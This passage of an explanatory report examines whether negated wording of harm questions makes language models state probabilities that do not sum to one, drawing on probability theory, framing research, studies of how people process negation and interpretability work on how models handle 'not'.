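# Does Negative Wording Change the Probabilities That Language Models State About Harm and Safety?

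## What a model's stated probability is, and what negative wording changes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will estimate the probability of a harm when asked. Suppose a company about to sell a new cleaning product gives a model the product sheet and asks how likely the product is to injure a user. The model answers 4%. In a new conversation, a colleague gives the model the same sheet and asks how likely the product is not to injure a user. The model answers 90%.

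The product didn't change overnight. It either injures the user or it doesn't, so a 4% chance of injury should go with a 96% chance of no injury, and the second answer is 6 percentage points below that. To find out whether real models produce mismatched pairs like this, and whether negative wording causes the mismatch, we first need to know what the two numbers are and exactly how the two questions differed.

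### Where the number comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or short numbers. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model and software produce a "4%" this way, like any other text. The stated probability is what the model wrote as its answer, whether a number or a word such as "unlikely".

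*ConfTuner* (2025), a paper on training models to express confidence, describes how a model produces the number. After the text "Confidence:", the model assigns a score to each candidate number from 0 to 100, and a standard formula turns those scores into probabilities that sum to 1. In a real example from Freedman and Toni's *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025), the candidate 95 had a probability of 0.803 and 90 had 0.179, while 98, 85 and 80 shared the remaining 2% or so. A model with these probabilities will usually write "95%", which is then its stated probability. The 0.803 is a token probability, which measures how likely the model was to write "95", not how likely the claim is to be true.

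The probabilities that models write are also coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), the model Qwen3-32B labeled a standard set of sentences as positive or negative and stated its confidence each time. It used only eight different values across the whole set, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. Such a model will seldom write "96%", so some small mismatches may be due only to rounding.

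Researchers often use token probabilities instead of the written number. They ask a yes-or-no question and record the probability that the first token of the reply is "yes". This measures a different quantity, and one can be a misleading guide to the other. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) put 480 pairs of opposite questions to one model, Qwen3.8-27B, and recorded both its stated and first-token probabilities. Each pair asked whether a certain label applied to a text and whether it did not apply, so the two probabilities should sum to 1. The stated pairs missed that total by 0.122 on average, and the first-token pairs missed it by 0.293. The errors also leaned in opposite directions. On average, the stated pairs summed to 0.054 too much and the first-token pairs to 0.264 too little.

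Two further results are consistent with this, though both concern a model's confidence in its own answer to a quiz question. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer the same and changed only the text before it. The answers' average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 inside the prompt that had originally produced them. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined the internals of Google's Gemma 3 27B and found that an answer's token probabilities explained only about 10% of the variation in the confidence the model then stated.

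Freedman and Toni distinguish confidence in an answer from the probability of an event. A model could have excellent grounds for saying that the cleaning product has a 4% chance of injuring someone, and the chance would still be 4%. The company needs to know how likely an injury is, and it receives the model's written number. Merdjanovska and colleagues note that some widely used commercial services do not return token probabilities, so the company often could not get them.

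### Why the second conversation has to be a fresh one

A model's answer depends on everything already in the conversation. If the colleague had asked the second question directly below the first, the model could have subtracted the earlier "4%" from 100. It would have answered 96%, which would have shown only that it can subtract.

A fresh conversation does not include the model's earlier answer. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, point out that separate requests create separate contexts, and that the axioms of probability cannot by themselves guarantee that the replies agree. Agreement has to come from the model treating the two questions as being about the same thing.

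Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked the small model Gemma-2-9b about dice, where the right answers are known. One question might be about rolling a 5, and its pair about rolling any other number. When the researchers asked the two questions separately, the sum of the answers differed from 1 by about 0.14 on average. When they put both events into one prompt and let the model reason first, the difference nearly disappeared. They made both changes at once, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

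Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, come closer to isolating the first. They asked the model GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's next-day return and varied the number of events per query. Asking about an event together with its complement made the answers more coherent, and asking about all fourteen events at once removed nearly all of the incoherence. Their standard test still uses one question per session, because that is closer to real use, where different questions come from different users with no shared context.

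So a model may be able to give a matching pair of probabilities and still fail to do so when two people each ask for one of them.

### Complementarity and the complement gap

The cleaning-product answers break complementarity, the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. This rule follows from two axioms. The probabilities of all possible outcomes total 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive outcomes occurs is the sum of their probabilities. "Harm occurs" and "harm does not occur" are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so their probabilities must sum to 1.

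Write *h* for the stated probability that harm occurs and *s* for the stated probability that no harm occurs, for the same event. Then

complement gap = *h* + *s* − 1

and for the cleaning product the gap is 0.04 + 0.90 − 1 = −0.06, or −6 percentage points. A negative gap means that the two answers together hand out too little probability, a positive gap that they hand out too much.

The second answer implies a 10% chance of injury (1 − 0.90), which is two and a half times the first answer's 4%. When harm is rare, a small gap between answers can be larger than the risk itself, as this six-point gap is. If the figures are rates per user, the first answer implies 4,000 injuries among 100,000 customers and the second implies 10,000.

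A Dutch book, which gives Andrews and Sarkar their title, also measures the gap in money. It is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. If we treat the model's answers as prices, a ticket that pays $1 if the product injures the user costs 4 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 90 cents. Someone who buys both pays 94 cents and collects $1 either way, for a profit of 6 cents.

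However, a gap of zero does not mean that a model's answers are accurate. A model that answered "50%" to every question would satisfy complementarity but be useless to the company. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns a fair coin a 10% chance of heads and a 90% chance of tails, which is coherent but wrong. When there is a gap, its size does not show which of the two answers is wrong. The true risk might be 4%, 10% or something else.

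One pair of answers is also weak evidence about a model, because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so asking the same question again can produce a different number. Imel and Qi show how large this effect can be. Suppose a model answers each of two opposite questions with 0.2 half the time and 0.8 half the time. Its average answers are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1, as they should. But a quarter of its individual pairs are 0.2 and 0.2, and another quarter are 0.8 and 0.8, so the sum of a pair is off by 0.3 on average. The −6 points in the invented case could be a stable lean or the result of chance, and only repeating the questions would show which.

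Averaging across products can hide gaps. A gap of +10 points on one product and −10 on another average to zero, so careful studies report the size of the gap as well as its sign.

### Four sentences about one product

So far only the event has changed, from harm to no harm. The probability word can also change, from "likely", which points towards the event happening, to "unlikely", which points towards it not happening. The first change is in event polarity and the second is in phrase polarity, and combining them gives four sentences.

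| | "Likely" | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm occurs** | The product is likely to cause harm. | The product is unlikely to cause harm. |
| **Harm does not occur** | The product is likely to cause no harm. | The product is unlikely to cause no harm. |

"Unlikely to cause harm" gives harm a low probability, while "likely to cause no harm" gives the absence of harm a high probability. The phrases differ in both the probability and the event it applies to. Both sound reassuring, and people use them interchangeably in ordinary talk.

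Each switch can change the stated probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models what percentage various probability words stand for. If "unlikely" were the exact opposite of "likely", the average percentages for the two words would sum to 100. They summed to about 96 for the models and to 85 in the human benchmark used for comparison. This test isolates the second switch, from "likely" to "unlikely", because the questions didn't mention a particular event.

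The grid comes from research on people. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalysed how 223 volunteers had interpreted sentences about climate change, some with "very likely" and some with "very unlikely". Negative wording made the volunteers' estimates less extreme and more scattered. But some of the negative sentences also negated the event. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent, which belongs in the bottom right cell and is hard to follow on first reading. The researchers suspected that these double negatives accounted for much of the effect but could not tell from their data, so they proposed the four-way design for a later study to test this.

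### Ways to write the negative

English has several ways to deny that something is harmful, and an experiment has to choose one.

- The word "not", or its relative "no": "does not cause harm", "causes no harm".
- A prefix: "unsafe", "harmless" having a suffix that does the same job.
- An antonym: "safe" in place of "harmful".
- A negative probability word: "unlikely", "improbable".

The list shows that "negative wording" is an ambiguous label, since it could describe a word's form or its meaning. "Unsafe" has a negative prefix but means that danger is present, while "safe" denies danger without any negative marker. A gap between the probabilities a model states for "safe" and "not harmful" is a distortion only if the two terms make the same claim, which is a separate question.

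A fifth option is to name the outcomes that remain when the event is ruled out. Li and colleagues used texts to which exactly one of three labels applied, so "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" described the same situation. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probability of "yes" still differed by 0.106 on average between the two wordings. For the negative wording, they asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" because the shorter "Is the label not X?" can suggest that the expected answer is yes.

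Imel and Qi avoided negative wording by describing worlds where a token was either red or blue and asking about each colour. All three small models they tested still gave pairs of probabilities that didn't sum to 1, so the word "not" can't be the only cause. When the researchers replaced "blue" with "not red", the mismatch grew for two of the models and shrank for the third.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests 29 models on negated questions that share one proposition and one correct answer and differ only in how they express the negation. Changing an incidental detail of the scenario, such as "party" to "meeting", moved a model's accuracy by 3.4 points on average, which the study describes as minor compared with the effects of negation and of the form of the question.

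### The question, the evidence and the answer

Negative wording can enter at three places, and it is easy to run them together.

Negative wording can appear in the question, the evidence or the answer. It appeared in the question about the cleaning product, where the company asked about injury and the colleague asked about its absence. In the evidence, a product sheet might report that 4 of 100 testers had a skin reaction or that 96 of 100 had none, while the question stays the same. In the answer, a model that can choose its own words might write "unlikely to injure" on one occasion and "very probably harmless" on another, leaving the reader to supply the numbers.

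An experiment that changes two of these together cannot show which one changed the estimate. But sometimes changing the question alone would be a mistake. In the simulations that Imel and Qi study, each request also contains the model's previous probability for the claim and the probabilities that other simulated agents gave. If the claim changes from "red" to "blue" but an earlier estimate of 0.25 stays the same, the request contains different information. The researchers therefore subtracted each of these probabilities from 1, so that 0.25 became 0.75, and left the factual evidence unchanged.

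Software increasingly acts on the probabilities that models state. Suppose the company sends any product with more than a 5% chance of injury to a toxicologist. The cleaning product would go straight to the shops on the first answer, but to the toxicologist on the second, which implies a 10% chance. Whoever reads the finished safety assessment will see one of those figures and probably won't know how the question was worded. Li and colleagues describe the same failure in automated pipelines. A program with a cruder rule, accepting any statement that is more likely than not, would have accepted both a statement and its negation in 47 of their 480 pairs if it had used the probabilities stated by Qwen3.8-27B.

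## When "safe" and "not harmful" make the same claim

To call the cleaning-product answers of 4% and 90% a distortion, we need an argument. Written out, it runs:

1. "The chance of injury is 4%" and "the chance of no injury is 96%" are logically equivalent, meaning that each is true whenever the other is.
2. Logically equivalent wordings carry the same information.
3. A rational estimator with the same information gives matching answers.
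4. So answers that don't match contain an error.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But "safe" is often not the opposite of "harmful", and even when two wordings are exact opposites, a speaker's choice between them can convey information. So mismatched answers to two loosely worded questions may not be a mistake.

### Safe, dangerous and neither

Two statements are contradictories when one must be true and the other false, as with "this user is injured" and "this user is not injured". Complementarity applies only to contradictories. Contraries, such as "the shirt is red all over" and "the shirt is blue all over", can't both be true but can both be false.

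A drug can be "safe" and also "cause harm". If a drug gives 3% of patients a mild rash, it causes harm, but many doctors would call it safe. In ordinary use, "safe" means that harm is rare enough and mild enough for the purpose, so a drug can be safe even if it gives thousands of people a rash. Suppose a model puts the chance that this drug harms a patient at 3% and the chance that the drug is safe at 99%. These figures are consistent even though they sum to 102%, because the first is the chance that one patient is harmed and the second is the chance that the drug meets a standard.

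"Safe" and "dangerous" are contraries if the standard allows something to be neither. A stepladder with worn rubber feet, for example, might be too shaky to count as safe but too solid to count as dangerous. If a model gives "safe" 70% and "dangerous" 10%, the other 20% may be its probability that the stepladder is neither. The complement gap would then be −20 points, even though the model had made no error.

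However, negation can remove the middle ground between two opposites. In *Negation, polarity and scale structure*, Alexandropoulou and Gotzner found that people take "not clean" to imply "dirty". If "safe" works like "clean", then "this ladder is not safe" implies that the ladder is dangerous, even though it seemed possible for a ladder to be neither.

| Pair of statements | Can both be true? | Can both be false? | Sum of their probabilities |
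|---|---|---|---|
| The user is injured / the user is not injured | No | No | Exactly 1 |
| The ladder is safe / the ladder is dangerous | No | Yes, if there is a middle ground | 1 or less |
| The drug is safe / the drug gives this patient a rash | Yes | Yes | Anything from 0 to 2 |

### The threshold inside "likely"

Probability words have thresholds too. The philosopher Seth Yalcin (2007) sketches an account in *Epistemic Modals* on which "it is probably raining" is true when the probability of rain is greater than ½, and "likely" works the same way. *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals* (Klecha) summarises a different view, from the linguist Daniel Lassiter, on which "possible" requires a probability above 0, "certain" requires a probability of 1, and "likely" requires a probability that reaches a level set by the context. For example, someone might call a reactor meltdown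 with a 10% chance alarmingly likely, even though rain with the same chance would not count as likely.

Klecha disputes parts of this theory but agrees that the standard for "likely" depends on context. One of Klecha's objections is that "certain" measures confidence in the evidence, on a different scale from "likely". If a candidate's victory couldn't be less likely, the candidate's defeat couldn't be more likely, but if the victory couldn't be less *certain*, the defeat isn't certain either. On this view, a model could be 10% certain that a product is harmful and 10% certain that it is harmless, because it has little evidence either way. Complementarity applies to "how likely" questions but, if Klecha is right, not to "how certain" ones.

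We can use thresholds to work out when "likely to cause no harm" and "unlikely to cause harm" make the same claim. Suppose "likely" means a probability of at least *t*, and "unlikely" means a probability of at most *u*. Then "likely to cause no harm" means that the probability of no harm is at least *t*, so the probability of harm is at most 1 − *t*. "Unlikely to cause harm" means that the probability of harm is at most *u*. The two bounds are equal only if *u* = 1 − *t*.

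"Likely to cause no harm" and "unlikely to cause harm" make the same claim if a person uses "likely" at 60% and above and "unlikely" at 40% and below. The claims differ for someone who starts using "likely" at 60% but uses "unlikely" only at 20% and below. That person would say that a product with a 30% risk of harm is likely to cause no harm, but not that it is unlikely to cause harm.

Official scales usually define "likely" and "unlikely" as mirror images. Teigen (2022) compares several in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. On the NATO scale, "likely" covers 60–90% and "unlikely" 10–40%, which mirror each other exactly. On the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" covers 66–100% and "unlikely" 0–33%, which do so to within a percentage point. But the scales differ from one another. The cleaning product's 4% risk is "unlikely" on the IPCC scale, "highly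 unlikely" on NATO's and "extremely unlikely" on the European Food Safety Authority's. A reader who applied the NATO scale to "the product is unlikely to injure a user" would conclude that the risk was at least 10%.

Without an official scale the match is looser still, since the percentages that people attach to "likely" and "unlikely" sum to well under 100.

### Moving the "not"

"Not likely to cause harm" and "likely not to cause harm" contain the same words but differ in the scope of "not". In the first phrase, "not" applies to "likely", so the phrase only denies that the probability of harm reaches the threshold for "likely". In the second, "not" applies to causing harm, so the probability of no harm must reach that threshold. If "likely" means at least 70%, the first phrase is literally true of any risk below 70%, including 50%, while the second requires a risk of 30% or less. With Yalcin's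 threshold of ½, the two phrases differ only when the risk is exactly 50%.

People tend to hear the weaker sentence as the stronger one. Someone who says "I don't think it will rain" usually means "I think it won't rain", although a person with no opinion could truthfully say the same thing. Linguists call this neg-raising, and "likely" is one of the words that allow it. A toxicologist who has seen no data might write "not likely to cause harm" to mean only that there is no basis for calling harm likely, but a reader may conclude that the product is probably harmless.

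"No evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm" also differ in what "no" applies to. The first is true of any untested product, while the second requires a test that would probably have revealed the harm. Suppose the company tries its product on 20 people, and none of them reacts. If the true risk were 4% per person, and one person's reaction had no bearing on another's, there would still be a 44% chance of seeing no reactions (0.96 multiplied by itself 20 times), so the trial is very weak evidence against a 4% risk. With 300 people, the chance of seeing no reactions would be about 1 in 200,000, so a trial with that result would be strong evidence that the risk is lower than 4%.

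### What a choice of wording gives away

Sometimes the two wordings are equivalent. If 85% of patients survive a treatment, then 15% die over the same period. Researchers who study framing, the effect of describing one fact in different ways, have long held that a rational person must respond identically to both descriptions, a principle they call description invariance.

*Framing Effects and Rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, argues that logically equivalent statements can still give a listener different information. If A and B are equivalent, anything that follows from A also follows from B, so it shouldn't matter which of them a person knows. But a participant in an experiment learns that *a speaker said A*, which is not equivalent to the fact that a speaker said B. If speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other, the choice is evidence about those reasons. Sher and McKenzie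 call this information leakage.

In one experiment, participants rolled a die six times and then described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had a die with five black sides and one white side. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of those with one black side described the outcome by counting black, compared with 36% of those with five black sides. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

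A listener who hasn't seen the die might think the two kinds equally probable. The speaker then says, "Black came up three times out of six." Bayes' rule weights each kind of die by how often it leads to that sentence, so the probability that black is the rare colour rises from 50% to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker had said "White came up three times out of six", the probability would have fallen to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, but the listener should draw different conclusions about the die from them.

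The same reasoning applies to medicine. A doctor who mentions a treatment's death rate gives a patient some reason to suspect that the rate is high for treatments of that kind. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) asked people about a doctor who could say either that 80% of patients were cured or that 20% remained sick. They added a pie chart to make the equivalence obvious. Just over half of the participants still thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of wording.

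These experiments used statements, but a question can leak information too. A colleague who asks how likely a product is to injure someone may have heard complaints, while one who asks how likely it is *not* to injure anyone may have seen good test results. A model that used both hints would raise its estimate of harm in the first conversation and its estimate of no harm in the second. Its answers would then sum to more than 1, and each could be reasonable given the information it had. Leakage could therefore justify a positive complement gap, but it does not readily justify the cleaning product's gap of −6 points, because hints of this kind raise the sum.

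### Four in a hundred, or at least four?

Another objection concerns how people interpret the numbers. In a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Some participants read that under one programme "200 people will be saved", while others read that "400 people will die". Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, points out that these outcomes are the same only if 200 means exactly 200 and 400 means exactly 400. Mandel uses the term "proof by arithmetic" for subtracting one number from 600 to get the other.

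In a version about 600 people in a war zone, Mandel asked participants how they had understood the number. 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so most participants had good reason to respond differently to the two descriptions. Those who had read the numbers as exact showed no framing effect. When Mandel stated both outcomes, that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the share who chose "at least" fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

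Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, found the same reading when the forecast contained a probability. They told 902 people that it was likely (or unlikely) that half of 1,000 threatened civilians would survive (or die), and asked exactly how many would. Some participants saw the probability in words, some as a percentage range and some in both forms. The averages below combine all three groups, with deaths converted into survivors.

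| Forecast | Average estimate of survivors |
|---|---|
| Likely that half will survive | 554 |
| Likely that half will die | 465 |
| Unlikely that half will survive | 424 |
| Unlikely that half will die | 633 |

Participants mostly took "unlikely that half will die" to mean that fewer than 500 people would die. If "half" meant exactly half, the phrase would leave open whether more or fewer would die. Across the four forecasts, about two-thirds of the answers fitted the reading "at least half". Careless reading doesn't seem to explain this, because the people who gave these answers were slightly better with numbers than the rest and no more likely to break the rules of probability elsewhere in the experiment.

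It is much less clear whether the "at least" reading accounts for the framing effect. In the blog post *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated one of Mandel's experiments with about two and a half times as many people, and the effect stayed strong even when the text said "exactly 200". McKenzie and colleagues also doubt that people read sums of money in gambles as minimums. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, questions whether the "at least" reading would make the responses rational even if it explained them. But the reading is common, and that is enough to cause problems for risk estimates.

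Suppose the product sheet says that 4 of 100 testers had a skin reaction. If "4" is read as "at least 4", more than 4 testers may have reacted. If the sheet instead says that 96 of 100 had no reaction, and "96" is read as "at least 96", then at most 4 reacted.

The model's answers could also be minimums. If it gives injury "at least 4%" and no injury "at least 90%", the answers are consistent, and the risk of injury is between 4% and 10%. Minimums for opposite claims can sum to less than 1 without contradiction, but not to more than 1, so this reading can explain a negative gap but not a positive one, the reverse of leakage. The "at least" reading therefore can't explain the average result in the experiment by Li, He and Li, where the stated probabilities of opposite claims summed to slightly more than 1.

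### When the excuses run out

Both excuses require some vagueness in the question. Leakage matters most when a listener has to judge something that the sentence leaves open. McKenzie and colleagues asked people how lean or fatty a package of ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, and 45% gave different ratings for "85% lean" and "15% fat". The labels don't include the market average, so the wording was a reasonable clue. If the researchers had asked what percentage of the beef was fat, the wording wouldn't have mattered, because either label gives the answer of 15%. A probability question about a defined event is similar, because the answer is the quantity itself and not a comparison with what is normal.

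One small exception is that a model estimating a risk has no label to copy from, so the question's wording could still be evidence about the number. It stops being evidence once the wording no longer depends on the product. If the company's software asks both questions about every product the company sells, a harmless product is as likely to prompt the injury question as a dangerous one, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to change the estimate. Assigning the wordings at random has the same effect, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge for experiments on people. But the model can't see how the software chooses the wording, so the prompt should include that information.

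The "at least" excuse is easier to remove, because the question can ask for a single best estimate. A model that then gives a minimum has not answered the question.

McKenzie and colleagues also defend framing effects on the grounds that a person may have no settled preference between two options and can reasonably choose either. An estimator could similarly argue that the evidence on the cleaning product supports only a range of risk, perhaps 4% to 10%, and that any figure in that range is acceptable. The accurate answers would then be matching ranges, 4–10% for injury and 90–96% for no injury. A model that gives one person "4%" for injury and another "90%" for no injury has used opposite ends of the risk range without giving either person the range.

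Removing the words can also remove framing effects. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, found that gain and loss wording stopped affecting models' risky choices when the scenarios were purely mathematical. A product sheet can't be written that way, so the questions have to be worded precisely.

### A test of equivalence

Two questions about harm are equivalent, and their answers should sum to 1, if together they meet four conditions.

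- They concern one outcome, happening to the same person or group. "Injure a user" could refer to one particular user or to anyone who buys the product. With a 4% risk per user, the chance that 100 users all escape injury is less than 2%.
- They cover one time window. A product that injures nobody on the first day may still cause a rash after a month of use.
- They use one severity cut-off. If one question counts any redness and the other counts only injuries that need a doctor, a mild rash is harm in the first and no harm in the second.
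- The negation covers everything else. "Not injured" has to include people with milder reactions and people who stopped using the product, as well as those who noticed nothing.

A quick way to check a pair is to look for a case in which both statements are true or both are false. If a drug causes only a mild rash, "the drug is safe" and "the drug causes harm" are both true. If a product is untested, "tests have shown harm" and "tests have shown no harm" are both false. When such a case exists, the probabilities a model gives for the two statements need not sum to 1.

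The questions about the cleaning product fail the test because neither gives a time window or a severity cut-off, and "a user" is ambiguous. A better version of the first would be: "A randomly chosen buyer uses this product as directed. What is your single best estimate, in percent, of the probability that within 30 days it causes this buyer an injury that needs medical treatment?" The second would change only "causes" to "does not cause" and add that milder reactions and no reaction both count as no injury. If the software always asks both questions and the prompt includes that fact, a model that answers 4% and 90% has made an error.

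## How people and language models process negation

When a model's answers to two precisely worded questions don't match, the word "not" is an obvious possible cause. Psychologists have studied its effects since the 1950s, mostly by timing people as they judged short sentences, and researchers can now trace how it changes the computations inside a model. These experiments show how a "not" in a question can fail to affect the answer, though the researchers didn't ask for probabilities.

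### Two ways to deal with "not odd"

In a 1959 experiment by the British psychologist Peter Wason, people took longer to complete negative sentences about coloured squares than affirmative ones. In 1961 Wason used sentences about numbers, such as "__ is not an odd number". Every participant who could describe a method had got rid of the negative, either by ignoring the "not" and reversing the resulting answer or by reading "not odd" as "even".

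In this report, *flipping* a negated question means answering it without the "not" and then reversing the answer. *Replacing* means swapping the negated phrase for a positive one, such as "even" for "not odd". With whole numbers, both methods always give the same answer, because a number that isn't odd is even. With harm, the answers can differ. For the question "How likely is this product not to injure the buyer?", flipping means estimating the chance of injury, say 4%, and subtracting it from 100% to get 96%. Replacing means estimating, for example, how likely the product is to "be safe for" the buyer. That estimate may not be 96%, because "safe" is not the exact opposite of "injures".

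Herbert Clark and William Chase (1972) showed people a sentence such as "The star isn't above the plus" with a picture of the two symbols, one over the other, and timed how quickly they judged the sentence true or false. People took longer and made more mistakes when the sentence was negative. According to *Verifying negative sentences* (Breheny, 2020), studies of this kind also frequently find that people judge a positive sentence faster when it is true, but a negative sentence faster when it is false.

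People can be slower to process a word even when it doesn't contain a "not". Psychology Software Tools, a company that distributes a version of the experiment, notes that Clark and Chase's participants processed "above" more quickly than "below", which suggested that people encode "below" at some level as "not above".

The classic explanation of these timings is that readers judge the claim a sentence denies, then flip the answer. Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, apply this to "A sparrow is not a vehicle". The reader first represents the claim that a sparrow is a vehicle and compares it with what they know. The two don't match, which slows the reader down. Then the reader applies the denial, which takes more time and turns "false" into "true". "A sparrow is not a bird" also contains a denial, but the claim it denies matches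 what the reader knows, so people reject it faster than they accept the sentence about the vehicle.

### What the brain responds to first

Fischler and colleagues looked for the comparison step in voltage recorded from the scalp. When a word doesn't fit what came before it, like "socks" in "He spread the warm bread with socks", the voltage dips, most strongly about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. This dip is called the N400. Participants saw each sentence in pieces ("A sparrow / is not / a vehicle") and indicated whether it was true.

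| Sentence | True or false | Larger dip at the last word? |
|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | True | No |
| A sparrow is a vehicle | False | Yes |
| A sparrow is not a bird | False | No |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle | True | Yes |

The dip followed the mismatch between "sparrow" and "vehicle", whether or not the sentence was true. It appeared between about 250 and 450 milliseconds after the last word, and the "not" seemed to make no difference in that window. Participants had less than a second to judge each sentence, according to *Dogs Cannot Bark*, a later study of the same effect.

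Giving people more time after they read a sentence changes the result. In *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm* (Lüdtke and colleagues, 2008), participants read a sentence and then saw a picture. When the picture came after 250 milliseconds, the N400 depended only on whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured object, even if only to say it was absent. When the picture came after 1,500 milliseconds, negation and the truth of the sentence also affected the N400.

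The reaction-time pattern also appears when people aren't asked to judge whether a sentence is true. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* describes an experiment by Kaup and colleagues in which people only had to say whether a sentence mentioned the two objects in a picture. The right answer was always yes, but people were still slower when a negative sentence was true of the picture than when it was false.

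### When the negation has a point

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, argued that earlier studies had often confused whether a sentence was true with whether it was natural to say. "A sparrow is not a vehicle", for example, is true, but people would rarely say it because hardly anyone would think a sparrow was a vehicle. They compared sentences that correct something a reader might believe, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", with sentences that don't, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous".

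When the context gave a reason for the negation, false endings produced a larger N400 dip than true ones. Readers had taken the "not" into account within a few hundred milliseconds, which Fischler's participants had seemed not to do. The test material in Nieuwland and Kuperberg's *Additional example sentences* includes a sentence about safety, "Traveling in Baghdad isn't very safe because of the war", along with versions that drop the "not" or replace "safe" with "dangerous". By the same reasoning, "this cleaner doesn't cause burns" should be easy to process after a complaint about burns, and harder without that context.

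Psychologists still disagree about how much context explains. In *Informative Use of Negation*, participants guessed the meanings of invented words, and sentences such as "A crilge is not a fish" corrected their wrong guesses. Although these negations were very informative, the N400 was still insensitive to the "not". Breheny adds that researchers have struggled to use context to explain why people are slower to accept true negatives than to reject false ones. So context can make negation easier for people to process, but it doesn't reliably remove the extra effort.

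### Models that register the "not" and answer wrongly anyway

The first tests of negation in language models used sentences with a missing word. Kassner and Schütze (2020) argued that models such as BERT, an early Google model that filled in blanks, did not learn negation well enough from ordinary text. Other researchers then found that some models of this kind did react to "not" if they had enough context. Truong and colleagues (2023) and García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) found that later models, which write whole answers, still had trouble with negation.

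Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The tests also looked only at the models' outputs. A wrong answer could mean that the "not" had no effect inside the model, or that something else outweighed its effect.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of language models. They wrote 162 questions in four formats each, which made 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair had two candidate endings, here "frog" and "dog". A model was right if it gave the correct candidate the higher score as the next token. The six models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and were base models, trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants.

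| Model | Correct on positive prompts | Correct on negated prompts | Sensitivity | Correct on negated prompts, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

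The sensitivity column suggests that the models weren't just guessing on the negated prompts, even though their accuracy was about the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the "not" moved the odds towards the right answer, by any amount. Suppose a model gives "frog" 100 times the probability of "dog" after the positive prompt, and only twice the probability after the negated one. The "not" has had a large effect in the right direction, but the model still ranks "frog" higher, as happened in a great many pairs.

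Saved copies of OLMo 2 from different stages of its training also provide evidence against guessing. The model's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. Guessing throughout would have kept accuracy near 50%, so the early fall suggests that the model tended to give the answer that would be correct without the negation.

Zhou and colleagues traced this behavior to particular parts of the models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and components called MLPs, which transform the information at each position. Some attention heads in the middle and later layers, which the researchers call shortcut heads, linked "amphibian" directly to "frog" whether or not the sentence was negated.

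To test this, they switched off the attention heads from a chosen layer upwards, so that each position could draw only on itself and the first token, which carries no meaning. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, to between 64% and 69%. Accuracy on positive prompts had almost reached its normal level by the layer where switching off the heads worked best, so the later heads added little on those prompts and mostly lowered accuracy on negated ones.

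The method improves the results, but about a third of the answers were still wrong, even at the best starting layer for each model. The table reports only these best results, which slightly overstates the improvement. Shortcut heads explain only some of the failures.

### How a model builds "not gas"

A network could get from "not an amphibian" to "dog" in two ways. Under *suppression*, it raises the scores of animals in general and lowers those of amphibians. Under *construction*, it forms a new representation of "not an amphibian", which raises the scores of fitting words such as "dog". Zhou and colleagues found both mechanisms in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and construction contributed more.

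1. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of the word it denies. By layer 4, a simple statistical test on the numbers at that position could tell almost perfectly whether the prompt had contained a "not".
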